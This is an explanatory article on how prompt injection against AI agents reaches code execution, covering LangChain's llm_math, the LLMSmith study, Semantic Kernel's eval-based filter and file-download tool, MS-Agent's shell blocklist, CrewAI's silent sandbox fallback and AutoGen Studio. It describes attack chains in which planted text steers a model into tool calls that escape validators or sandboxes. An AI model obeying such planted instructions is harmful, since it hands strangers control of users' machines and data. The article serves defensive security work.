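# How prompt injection and hijacked AI panels lead to code execution in agent frameworks, coding tools and browsers

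## How text that an agent reads becomes code that a computer runs

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, visit a web page or start a program. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are ordinary software the model can call to do things like fetch a page, query a database or run a script. Agents now summarise pages inside web browsers, and coding agents read, write and run code on developers' machines. Because agents act on real computers and read text that strangers wrote, an attacker can sometimes run a program on somebody else's machine by planting a sentence in a web page or code repository.

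A model uses tools through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of functions, with a description of each one and of the values it accepts. When a task needs one of them, the model writes a structured request that names the function and fills in the values (the arguments). The program around the model, not the model itself, runs the requested function and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

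Few developers write that loop from scratch. Most take it from an agent framework, a software library that connects a model to tools and turns the model's output into function calls. LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel are well-known examples. Microsoft likens these frameworks to an operating system for agents. Researchers look for flaws in them because a mistake in how a framework maps model output to tools can affect many of the applications built on it.

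### Instructions and data in one stream

Well-built software keeps instructions separate from data. For example, a program can send a database a query with a blank in it and supply the customer's name separately, so that the database treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command. Language models have no such separation. They receive the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the fetched web page and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of text, which they then continue. A developer can add a label ("what follows is only a web page"), but the label is more text in the same sequence. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a 2023 post from the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), explains in terms from network engineering that the control plane and the data plane are inseparable because a single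 prompt contains both.

Prompt injection exploits that. The term covers any text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, as NVIDIA defines it, the attacker talks to the model himself. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with first showing that a crafted input could displace a developer's instructions, and Greshake and colleagues with extending the idea to instructions hidden in outside data.

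Indirect prompt injection is more worrying for an agent on a personal computer, because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. *Cuckoo Attack* (2025), a paper on AI code editors, lists places where attackers can plant text, including the README files that introduce projects on GitHub, posts on technical forums, and developers' blogs. It also mentions that Bing Chat could pick up instructions from HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers don't display.

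### From a recipe to a file on the disk

An injection that merely changes an answer may do little damage. NVIDIA gives the example of a shoe shop's chatbot that tells customers they are silly geese. The serious outcome is remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker's code runs on a machine that the attacker has no legitimate access to. The host is the computer the agent runs on. A sink is the point where a program executes data as code or uses it in some other dangerous operation. The classic example is Python's "eval" function, which evaluates a string of characters as Python.

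Suppose someone asks an agent to open a web page with a soup recipe for four people and work out the quantities for twelve. The agent has one tool that fetches pages and another that does arithmetic. The arithmetic tool passes whatever text it receives to Python's "eval", which can calculate sums but also runs any other Python expression.

1. Planted text enters. The owner of the recipe page has added a line, invisible to human readers, that asks AI assistants to give their calculator a piece of Python which creates an empty file named "soup". The fetching tool returns this line along with the ingredients.
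2. The model takes it up. The line now stands in the same stream as the user's request, and the model treats it as part of the job.
3. The model issues a tool call. It names the calculator and supplies the piece of Python as the argument. As a request this is perfectly well formed.
4. The tool passes the argument to a sink. The calculator makes no check that it has received arithmetic, and gives the string to "eval".
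5. The effect reaches the host. Python runs the code with the same permissions as the agent, and an empty file appears on the user's disk.

An empty file hurts nobody. Other code could have used the same permissions to copy the user's passwords.

Every step in that list except the second is conventional software behaviour, and the mistake in the calculator is a familiar one in web programming. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examined eight classes of web attack and concluded that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to an existing sink rather than adding a new flaw. In some cases they call the model a "confused deputy", the established term for a program that an outsider induces to misuse its legitimate powers. Five of the eight classes rest on documented cases, but the researchers constructed the scenarios for the other three by analogy, so their conclusion is less well supported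 for those three.

### Three kinds of fault

Designers can add two kinds of barrier, sandboxes and approval prompts. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. If the calculator ran in a sandbox, the file would appear inside it and the host would not change. A sandbox escape is an effect outside the sandbox that its rules were meant to prevent. An approval prompt is a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. In the soup example, it would come between the third and fourth steps.

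When an attack still gets through, the cause is one or more of three faults. The model may have followed instructions in text that it should have treated only as content. The software may have acted on the model's output without checking it, as the calculator did. Or the sandbox may have left something unprotected, such as a folder that should have been out of reach or a file inside the permitted area that a program on the host later reads and acts on.

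A model obeying planted text and a program misplacing trust in the model's output are separate problems that need different fixes. Whether a model obeys planted text is a matter of probability. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a small ticketing application and ran five attack scenarios on it with seven different models, and susceptibility varied substantially between models. Switching to a more resistant model lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* accordingly starts from the principle "Assume prompt injection". A programmer can, however, remove misplaced trust in the output. For example, a calculator that accepts only digits and arithmetic signs will reject the planted Python whatever the model does. Such a rule is called an allowlist because it permits only what is listed, whereas a blocklist forbids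 only what is listed.

An attack rarely needs all three faults. The soup example has no sandbox, so the attack needs only a model that follows instructions in the text it reads and a calculator that runs whatever the model sends it. A coding agent is built to run code that the model wrote, so its designers rely on a sandbox to contain the results. An attacker then needs a model that follows such instructions and a gap in the sandbox.

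*Generative AI Models* (2024), a survey of risks for industry and public authorities, describes a website that answers mathematical questions by having a model write code and then running that code on the site's own server. An attacker can simply visit the site and ask for harmful code. The model writes the code its user requested, so the attack needs only one fault, which is that the site trusts the model's output enough to run it.

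An attack may even begin without a model processing a malicious prompt. In one scenario that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed, a forged request from the victim's logged-in browser first writes false entries into the agent's stored memory.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found that attackers sometimes do not need prompt injection, because loosely written agent instructions leave enough room for abuse. Its researchers built the same investment assistant in both CrewAI and AutoGen and ran the same attacks on each. They attributed the results to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, not to the frameworks. Readers have reason for some caution about the recommended remedies, because Palo Alto Networks sells a product that detects prompt injection at runtime, and content filtering is among the remedies for eight of the nine attack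 scenarios. The comparison of the two frameworks does not depend on the remedies, and the group has published its code.

Specialists do not entirely agree on which fault is to blame. In 2023, NVIDIA's red team called prompt injection the core issue. Microsoft's researchers hold that the model behaves exactly as designed when it turns language into tool calls, and that the vulnerability lies in how frameworks and tools trust the result. Microsoft's framing seems more useful for fixing flaws, because NVIDIA itself judged that injection "cannot be effectively mitigated", which leaves the surrounding software as the part that engineers can repair. Both companies advise treating whatever the model produces as if an attacker had written it.

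### Where the problem was first found

A real predecessor of the soup calculator was llm_math, a component included in LangChain in early 2023. It took a mathematical question in plain language, had a model write Python to solve it, and executed the Python. The design relied on the prompt template, the fixed text wrapped around each question, to keep the model to mathematics, but the template could not enforce that limit. The user's words shaped the model's output, which went to an evaluation engine with full access to a Python interpreter, so anyone who could ask a question could run code.

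A third party reported the flaw publicly on LangChain's GitHub page on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain did not fix it immediately. At the end of March, NVIDIA, which had found the flaw independently, requested a CVE, a public identifier for a software flaw. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the CVE catalogue with backing from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

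MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), published on April 5, lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected, while NVIDIA lists its exploit as fixed in version 0.0.141. The flaw has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker can exploit it over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by a victim, and because the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. CVSS measures how severe a flaw would be if exploited, so a high score is not evidence that anyone has exploited it. CISA's assessment, added to the same record in February 2025, lists exploitation as "none".

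The record also names a LangChain component but no model, although NVIDIA had run its demonstration on OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA later defended the general practice of leaving models out of such records.

Two other LangChain components had the same structure. One let an attacker make the server send web requests to any address they chose, and the other let them run database commands. LangChain removed all three components from its core library. In August 2023 another component, PALChain, entered the catalogue for executing code through Python in much the same way, again with a score of 9.8, according to *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

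Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) found such flaws in more than one project in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, which they describe as the first systematic investigation. Their analysis tool, LLMSmith, starts at a sink such as "eval" and traces the calls backwards until it reaches a function that an application developer would expose to users. The first version of the study covered six frameworks and found 13 flaws. The expanded version covered 11 frameworks and found 20, for which the researchers received 13 CVE identifiers. In most frameworks, the path from user to sink was only a few calls long. A prompt could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws, while a loaded file or a request sent straight to the framework's interface could trigger the other three without misleading a model.

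Auto-GPT was the only framework in which LLMSmith found nothing exploitable. Auto-GPT ran each piece of code in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files. But Liu and colleagues note that other researchers had already escaped the container by overwriting the file that configured it, an early example of a sandbox with incomplete restrictions.

The same team then tried their prompts on 51 public web applications. Seventeen were vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution, and in 14 cases the researchers could take full control of the server. Of the 16, seven ran the test commands on a plain request, seven required wording that got past the model's restrictions, and two required code that escaped a restricted Python environment. Of the 34 applications that resisted the attacks, 13 were malfunctioning and 10 could not run code. Only two resisted because of a deliberate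 protection against code execution, which was to run the code in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.

The success rate of one in three is a poor guide to web applications in general, because the researchers looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable. They chose 24 of the 51 because the public source code called a function already known to be vulnerable, and their attacks succeeded on 14 of those. They found the other 27 by keyword, without seeing the code beforehand, and succeeded on three.

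Some systems still execute model output, even though LangChain moved the affected components out of its core library in 2023 and the models of that period are several generations old. In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team ranked executing model output among the most serious and recurring problems in the systems it assessed. In 2026, Microsoft disclosed that a search filter in its Semantic Kernel had been passing text supplied by the model to "eval".

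## Microsoft Semantic Kernel: a search filter and a file transfer that ran attacker code

Microsoft described two flaws in Semantic Kernel in a post on May 7, 2026. Semantic Kernel is open source and has editions for Python and .NET, Microsoft's development platform. The company's security researchers found both, and its developers had fixed them by the end of February. The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in the search filter of the Python edition, which evaluated a search term as code. In the second, CVE-2026-25592, the .NET edition gave the model a tool that could save a file anywhere on the host where the agent had write permission.

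### A city name inside a line of Python

To demonstrate the first flaw, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. They put the hotel records in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which keeps each record in working memory with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the record's meaning. They gave the model a search function that takes a city name. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the function with "Paris" as the argument. A filter then discards hotels in other cities, and the framework compares the vectors of the remaining hotels with the request.

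The attacker's text enters through anything that influences the model, and the model passes it to the search filter as the name of a city. The filter only needs to compare two pieces of text, but Semantic Kernel wrote the comparison as a line of Python source code and passed it to `eval`. For Paris, the line was `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, a short unnamed function that takes a hotel record and reports whether its city is Paris. The framework inserted the model's argument between the quotation marks unchanged.

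Even a search for a hotel in the Italian city of L'Aquila would fail. The apostrophe closes the quotation after the L, and Python tries to read the rest of the name as code. The rest isn't valid Python, so the search stops with an error. An attacker would instead enter a "city" whose remainder is valid Python. Microsoft compares this with early web applications, in which programmers put visitors' input straight into database queries.

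In Semantic Kernel's older kind of filter, the developer named a field and the value it should equal, and neither became part of a program. In a June 2025 post, Microsoft (2025) presented lambda expressions as the replacement, saying they were easier to read and could express more complicated conditions. Lambdas become dangerous when the framework writes them itself and inserts a value supplied by the model. A lambda that a developer writes by hand is ordinary code and does no harm.

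An attack was possible only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent used the search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. The second condition probably excluded many large deployments, because Microsoft's documentation recommends that store for prototypes and for cases that need very fast access to data in memory. Nobody has published a count of the agents that met both conditions. The framework has 27,000 stars on GitHub, but these are users' bookmarks and don't measure installations.

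With a single prompt, the researchers made their agent call the search function with a crafted city name, which opened the Windows calculator on the computer running the agent. Security researchers often use the calculator as harmless proof that they could have started any program. In a real deployment, the program would start on the server that hosts the agent. The attacker's code ran without a sandbox, so it had the agent's own permissions.

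### Why the validator let it through

The framework's developers had anticipated that someone might put code in a filter. Before evaluating the line, Semantic Kernel parsed it into an abstract syntax tree, which represents every name, comparison and function call in the code as a separate node. A validator then checked the tree and accepted only a single lambda expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions. It also rejected any line containing a name on a blocklist, such as "eval", "exec" or "open". The developers had removed Python's built-in functions from the environment in which the line ran, so any dangerous ones missing from the blocklist should still have been unavailable.

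The researchers got past all of this with one line. The line passed the first check because it was a well-formed lambda with hostile code in its body. Removing the built-in functions did not stop it, because that removed only the usual names for powerful functions and left the functions themselves in memory. Each Python value has a reference to its type, and types have references to related types, so code can start at a harmless value and follow the references to the part of Python that loads other modules. From there it can start programs. The validator's list did not include several of the names the researchers used along this route.

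Adding those names would have blocked only that route. Microsoft points out that the validator also did not check one of Python's notations, so an attacker might have passed the check by writing a forbidden name in that notation, though the researchers did not need to.

The developers of a blocklist for evaluated code have to know every route to every dangerous function, including routes through any libraries the application loads, because an attacker needs to find only one they missed. For an allowlist, they need to know what the program legitimately does, which for a hotel search is little more than a comparison. If an allowlist omits something users need, a search fails and somebody complains, whereas an omission from a blocklist causes no trouble in normal use and can go unnoticed until a researcher or an attacker looks for it.

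Other tools have also relied on blocklists. Pillar Security's *n8n sandbox escape*, a security vendor's report on its own discovery, describes how researchers escaped the sandbox of the workflow tool n8n, even though n8n parsed JavaScript expressions and checked them against a list of dangerous properties. MS-Agent, another agent framework, used a blocklist to filter shell commands.

### What the repair changed

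Microsoft describes the repair as four layers of protection, three of which permit only what is listed:

- The tree may contain only certain kinds of node, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values.
- Where the tree contains a function call, the function must be on a list of safe ones.
- The only name that may stand by itself is the lambda's own parameter, which is "x" in the hotel example.
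- The filter may not use the attributes (named parts of an object) that lead from a value to its type and onwards.

The last layer is still a blocklist, but if an attacker found an attribute it missed, the other layers would prevent the code from naming an outside object or calling an unlisted function.

After the fix, an attacker can still mislead the model into sending a strange city name, but the resulting filter should no longer be able to start a program. As Microsoft describes the fix, the framework still evaluates the filter as a lambda, and the description does not mention escaping quotation marks in the city name. If the framework still pastes the name in unchanged, a crafted name might change which hotels the search returns, because the new rules permit boolean logic. That is far less serious than running a program, but it could matter where a filter keeps customers from seeing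 each other's records. A filter that held the city as data and compared it directly, as the older kind did, would avoid both problems.

Microsoft says that upgrading to version 1.39.4 of the Python edition is enough, but that version does not seem to have introduced all four layers together. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026), an entry in a European database of software flaws, links to a code change that blocks dangerous attribute names. The security vendor Miggo examined that change and likewise describes it as adding a set of forbidden attributes, which corresponds to only one of the four layers.

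Some of the others may have come earlier. NewReleases, a service that tracks software updates, lists a change in version 1.39.2 that "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which sounds like a move from a blocklist to an allowlist. If so, the allowlist was not sufficient at first, because the official record counts every version before 1.39.4 as vulnerable. A copy of the project's change log hosted by Morph shows a further "refinement" of the filter on March 12.

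### A download tool that the model should not have had

The second flaw involved SessionsPythonPlugin, a Semantic Kernel component that lets an agent run Python written by the model. The code runs in a sandbox on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and the sandbox's file system is separate from the host's.

The plugin includes upload and download functions so that an agent can, for example, copy a spreadsheet from the host into the sandbox for analysis and copy a finished chart back out. Both functions run on the host because they need access to files in both places.

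As in the hotel example, the attacker starts with text that influences the model, but here the download function acts on the model's output. In the .NET edition, a developer had attached a label that made this function available to the model as a tool, which Microsoft says was an accident. Semantic Kernel therefore sent the model a description of the function and its parameters, including where on the host to save the downloaded file. The function saved the file there without checking the location.

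The missing check mattered less when only a developer's own code called the function, because the developer would normally set the location. Once the function became a tool, the model set the location, so an attacker who could influence the model could set it too.

An attacker would inject instructions that make the model use two tools in succession. The model would first create a script inside the sandbox, which the plugin allows and which does not harm the host. It would then download the script to a location on the host chosen by the attacker. The attacker would not need to find a weakness in the sandbox's container, because a trusted function outside it would copy the script to the host's disk.

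The download function only copies data, so another program on the host has to run the saved script later. In Microsoft's example, the script is saved to the Windows Startup folder, so Windows would run it the next time the user signed in, possibly long after they had finished with the agent. Several coding agents had a related weakness, in which a program on the host later ran a file that the agent had written inside its sandbox.

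This version of the attack works only if the host runs Windows, the agent's process has permission to write to the Startup folder, and somebody signs in. A server that nobody signs in to might keep the file for months without running it. An attacker who can choose any location could save the file elsewhere, but Microsoft describes only this route from a saved file to running code.

The upload function lacked the same check in both the Python and .NET editions. This flaw let an attacker read files on the host rather than write them. The function accepted the path of any file on the host, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy a password file or login key into the sandbox. Code in the sandbox could then read the stolen file, but the attacker would still need a way to get it out.

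The main fix in .NET version 1.71.0 removed the label from the download function. The model no longer receives a description of the function and cannot call it, so the attacker's script stays in the sandbox.

Developers can still call the function from their own code, so Microsoft added a check on the file location. The check first works out the full path, so that an instruction such as "go up one folder" cannot disguise the real destination, and then compares that path with an allowlist of folders. This protects applications whose code passes the function a file location supplied by a user or a model.

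Microsoft describes the new upload protections as opt-in, so developers have to turn them on. This is weaker than having them on by default, because the developers most at risk may not have heard of the flaw.

For people who could not upgrade, GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), suggests writing a function invocation filter that checks the file location in every upload and download. Such a filter is code that Semantic Kernel runs each time it invokes a registered function (Microsoft, 2024). It is unrelated to the search filter in the hotel finder.

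### Dates, versions and scores

The file-transfer flaw became public first, in MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026). The search-filter flaw followed thirteen days later, in MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). Microsoft's post covers them in the opposite order.

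| | Search filter | File transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-26030 | CVE-2026-25592 |
| CVE record published | February 19, 2026 | February 6, 2026 |
| First repaired version | Python 1.39.4 | .NET 1.71.0 and Python 1.39.3 |
| Type of weakness | Code injection | Path traversal (failure to keep a file location within permitted folders) |
| Score in the CVE record | 10 | 10 |
| Score in other databases | 9.9 | 9.9 |

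Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) preserves the record for the file-transfer flaw as of February 6, when it listed .NET 1.70.0 as the fixed version. The current record lists 1.71.0, so anyone who upgraded based on the original notice should check their version again.

GitHub's advisory for the same flaw mentions only .NET in its title, but it also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, lists them too. The likely reason is the upload function, whose missing check affected both editions. A Python developer who updated only to 1.39.3 would still have had the vulnerable search filter, which was fixed in 1.39.4.

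The scores of 9.9 and 10 come with identical ratings, as GCVE (2026) shows for the search filter, so the difference between them does not reflect a disagreement about how serious the flaws are. These ratings differ from those of LangChain's llm_math in two ways: the attacker needs a low-privilege account, and the effects extend beyond the vulnerable component.

The CVSS formula converts the ratings into two subscores, 3.1 for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and 6.0 for its impact. Because the effects extend beyond the component, the formula multiplies the sum of the subscores by 1.08, which gives about 9.83, and rounds up to the next tenth, 9.9. The score would be 10 if the attacker needed no account.

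Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent about whether an attacker must sign in. *GitHub* (2026), a Microsoft security notice from March 10 named after the organisation that issued the CVE number, says in one answer that any authenticated attacker could exploit the search filter flaw and in another that the attacker would not need to sign in. Both can be true of different applications, since a developer might put the same agent behind a company login or on a public website. The notice gives the flaw a score of 9.9 and rates it "Important", a step below "Critical" on Microsoft's separate severity scale.

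CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw, but it assessed the search filter flaw less than a day after its CVE record appeared and the file transfer flaw after three days. Microsoft's March notice still listed the search filter flaw as not exploited and rated future exploitation unlikely. GCVE displays a statistical forecast, dated June 14, that put the chance of exploitation within the following 30 days at about 0.1%.

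The security vendor Wiz's page *CVE-2026-26030*, which is labeled as AI-generated, also reports no confirmed attacks, but it says a working demonstration of the exploit is publicly available. It gives February 10 as the release date of Semantic Kernel's Python version 1.39.4. If that date is right, the fix was available nine days before the CVE record and almost three months before Microsoft's detailed post.

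Some attacks may have gone unreported. Microsoft advises organisations to work out when they ran a vulnerable version and to search their computers' records from that period for signs such as an agent unexpectedly starting a command line. It supplies searches for this, and it also sells the security software that collects such records. The advice is still sensible for organisations that use another vendor's product, because upgrading does not undo an earlier break-in.

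Microsoft's post gives stronger evidence for the search filter attack than for the file transfer attack. The researchers report opening the calculator through the search filter, but they describe the file transfer attack as something an attacker could do and do not report running it from start to finish. They ran the hotel demonstration on a local model and give no success rate for its prompt, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often another model would pass on the crafted city name.

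### Whether the model can serve as a security boundary

Microsoft's general conclusion is that "your LLM is not a security boundary". A security boundary is a limit that holds for any input, such as the isolation between a sandbox and its host. The company therefore tells developers to treat every tool argument a model can influence as attacker-controlled.

A better model would not have fixed the search filter flaw, although it might have blocked one way of reaching it. The best evidence is the security notice from March, which describes an attack that involves no model. In that attack, an application lets its users submit search filters, and one user submits a malicious one. The public demonstration that Wiz mentions also passes its filter straight to the framework.

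The file transfer is a less straightforward example. An outsider ordinarily could not have called the download function without a model, so the model gave the attacker a way in. But the developers had not intended the model to be able to call that function, and the fix removed that ability. Microsoft's rule about arguments would have helped here too, because a developer who assumed an attacker could choose the file location would have restricted it from the start.

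Models do stop some attacks. In Microsoft's public exercise based on the hotel finder, players who attack the agent have to get past its defences against suspicious requests as well as the validator. Microsoft also recommends filters that look for malicious intent in what the model reads. These measures are worth having, but they aren't a security boundary, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

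Microsoft's further claim that the model "isn't the issue" is harder to accept. A user who asks for a hotel doesn't want the agent to follow a stranger's instruction to run a search with code in place of the city name, and a model that refused would be a better model. One can agree that developers should not rely on the model for security and still regard its obedience as a fault.

The practical advice for the developer of a hotel finder is the same either way. The application already has a list of cities in its database and can check the model's argument against it before starting a search. This check accepts L'Aquila and rejects anything that isn't a city name, so the application doesn't have to determine whether the text is dangerous.

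## MS-Agent, CrewAI and AutoGen Studio: three other routes to a shell

A shell command is much harder to check than a simple input such as a city name. A shell is a program that runs typed commands and starts other programs, so an agent with access to one can do nearly anything its user could do at the keyboard. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in three agent projects that could give an attacker this access. MS-Agent relied on a filter that let through commands it should have blocked, CrewAI replaced a strong sandbox with a weak one without a warning, and AutoGen Studio trusted callers that appeared to be on the same machine.

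### MS-Agent: a blocklist in front of a shell

MS-Agent is an open-source framework from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models. Its agents write code, analyse data and work with other tools. Its built-in shell tool passes commands to the host's operating system. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes the flaw in that tool, CVE-2026-2256. The report comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a CISA-sponsored group that relays reports of flaws between researchers and software makers.

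The attacker's text enters through the chat or through material a user gives the agent, such as a document to summarise or code to analyse. If the model follows the text, it sends a harmful command to the shell tool. The tool checks the command against a blocklist of regular expressions, or text patterns. If no pattern matches, the shell runs the command with all the permissions of the MS-Agent process. CERT/CC reports that attackers can write harmful commands that the default patterns miss.

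MS-Agent's regular-expression filter was cruder than Semantic Kernel's validator, which parsed each line first. A regular expression matches only the characters of a command, but a shell accepts many spellings of the same command. In SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*, Itamar Yochpaz, who reported the flaw, calls this kind of filter a known unsafe pattern.

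CERT/CC recommends a strict allowlist instead. This would work well for an agent with a narrow job, such as running a project's tests, that needs only two or three commands. It would protect a general coding agent less, because the list would have to include the Python interpreter or something like it, which can run anything. For such an agent, CERT/CC's other recommendations of using a sandbox or an account with as few permissions as possible probably matter more.

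ModelScope did not answer when CERT/CC notified it on January 15, 2026, and CERT/CC published its note on March 2 without a statement or patch from the company. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026), lists every version up to and including v1.6.0rc1 as affected. The project was still active later in March, but VPN Central's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands* found no advisory or confirmed fix. The copy of the record in OSV's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026) changed on August 12 and still listed no fixed version.

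The maintainers may have changed the filter since then without announcing it, and the CVE record wouldn't automatically show the change. Without a statement from them, it is safer to assume that newer versions have the flaw too. Operators can avoid it by disabling the shell tool or by using the agent only on material from trusted sources, though the second option rules out much of what people want agents for.

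Published severity scores for the flaw differ. OpenCVE, a vulnerability database, shows a CVSS score of 6.5, while BeyondMachines' *Critical MS-Agent Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover via AI Prompt Injection* gives 9.8. A score of 6.5 looks too low for a flaw that lets a stranger run any command the agent's account can run. The actual damage would depend on that account's access, which could range from very little in a locked-down container to the whole machine with administrator rights.

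The day after publication, CISA listed the flaw's exploitation status as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed but CISA knew of no attacks. In April the flaw was also not in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used.

### CrewAI: a sandbox that gave way without a warning

CrewAI coordinates several agents on a shared task. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four flaws in CrewAI's own code and default settings. The problems Unit 42 found were in an application built on CrewAI, not in the framework.

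Two of CrewAI's vulnerabilities involve a fallback to weaker isolation. Its Code Interpreter Tool normally ran model-written Python in a Docker container. If the tool could not reach Docker, it ran the code in a weaker environment named SandboxPython. CVE-2026-2287 covers the fallback, and CVE-2026-2275 covers what the code could do in SandboxPython.

SandboxPython stopped code from importing modules on a blocklist, but the list omitted `ctypes`, a standard Python module for calling C functions. Restrictions written in Python do not apply to C functions, so code that called them through `ctypes` could escape the sandbox and act on the host.

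The omission is the same kind of mistake as the one in Semantic Kernel's validator. The fallback is a different design fault. The Code Interpreter failed open, meaning it kept running when a protection was missing. Had it failed closed, it would have reported that Docker was unavailable and run nothing, and the developer would have restarted Docker. Instead, the agent kept producing answers, so the developer had no reason to investigate.

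CrewAI partly disputed CERT/CC's description. It said that the tool checked for Docker at the start of every execution and that the documentation mentioned the fallback. The first point corrects the suggestion that there was no check, but a check is of limited use if the program continues with less protection when the check fails. CrewAI conceded this when it acknowledged that the fallback was silent and that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout.

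To attack the host through the fallback, an attacker needed an agent to which the developer had added the Code Interpreter or for which the developer had turned on the setting that allowed code execution. The attacker also had to influence the agent, either by talking to it or by planting text in something it read. Finally, Docker had to be missing or not working. Neither CERT/CC nor CrewAI describes a way for the attacker to stop Docker, so the attacker would have had to rely on it having already failed or never having been installed. CERT/CC adds that a tool running in its "unsafe mode" gave the attacker full remote code execution.

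The other two flaws let an attacker read data. CVE-2026-2285 was in a tool for loading JSON files, and that tool opened any file the model specified. CVE-2026-2286 was in the search tools, which fetched any web address they received. This second flaw is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly. A cloud server can often reach internal services that refuse outsiders, including a metadata service that may supply login credentials.

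CERT/CC describes how an attacker could combine the four. A prompt injection makes the model run code through the interpreter, and the weak fallback lets that code run on the host. The attacker can then use the file loader and the search tools to obtain passwords and cloud credentials, and use those to get into other systems.

SecurityWeek's claim that all four flaws depend on the Code Interpreter seems too strong. CERT/CC attributes only CVE-2026-2275 directly to that tool. A loader that opens any file and a search tool that fetches any address are dangerous even in an agent that can't run code, so developers who had never enabled code execution still had a reason to update.

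Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found the flaws, and CERT/CC notified CrewAI on January 5, 2026. By the time the note appeared on March 30, CrewAI had proposed adding `ctypes` to the blocklist and was considering an option to fail closed. In a May 20 statement, CrewAI said it had removed the Code Interpreter completely, along with the fallback, and now told developers to use external sandboxes from companies such as E2B and Daytona. It had also added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools.

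CrewAI says that its current releases fix all four flaws. According to the main text of the CERT/CC note, no complete patch exists, but that passage seems to predate CrewAI's statement further down the page. The note gives no version numbers.

Removing the tool is a better fix than a longer blocklist because it leaves no weak sandbox to fall back to. But developers must now choose a sandbox and connect it properly themselves. Some will probably keep the old tool and its flaws by staying on an old version.

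The fix for web addresses was incomplete. According to Rapid7, a security company, the new check looked up an address once, compared the result with a blocklist, and returned the address unchanged for another part of the program to fetch. By then the address could lead somewhere else, for example if the outside site redirected the request to an internal one. The flaw, CVE-2026-62240, affects versions before 1.15.1, so anyone who updated CrewAI in May should update again. Developers can also switch off the path check with a setting, so it is worth checking that it is still on.

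Action1, which sells patching software, lists severity scores in *CVE-2026-2275* of 9.8 for the fallback and the request forgery, 9.6 for the escape through `ctypes` and 7.5 for the file loader. The page describes one flaw as "demonstrated in the wild", but it mentions only a public proof of concept, not an attack.

### AutoGen Studio: a web page that could reach a local service

On June 18, Microsoft (2026) described an attack called AutoJack in which the model only had to open a web page, rather than pass on the attacker's command or code as in MS-Agent and CrewAI.

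AutoGen is a Microsoft Research framework for building multi-agent systems, and AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for trying them out quickly. It runs on the developer's own computer and listens for requests at localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Programs on other machines normally can't connect to a service that listens only there, so developers often treat localhost as private.

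One part of AutoGen Studio started MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Starting a server requires running a command. AutoGen Studio took this command directly from the web address of the incoming request and ran it without checking that the program had anything to do with MCP, so a request could start any program on the computer.

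AutoGen Studio had two protections that should have kept strangers from reaching the MCP service. The first was an optional login, for example through GitHub. The component that enforced logins skipped the MCP addresses because AutoGen Studio's own developers expected the MCP service to make its own check, but nobody wrote that check. Turning on the GitHub login therefore protected the other parts of the application but left the MCP service open.

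The second protection was a check on a connection's origin. When a script on a web page opens this kind of connection, the browser reports which site the page came from. AutoGen Studio accepted only localhost as the origin, so it should have rejected a connection opened by a script on a hostile site the developer visited.

Microsoft's researchers tested the chain with a small application called "Web Content Summarizer". A user enters a web address, and an AutoGen agent opens the page in a browser with no visible window and summarises it. When the researchers entered the address of a hostile page, a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio on the same computer, and AutoGen Studio launched the Windows calculator under the developer's account.

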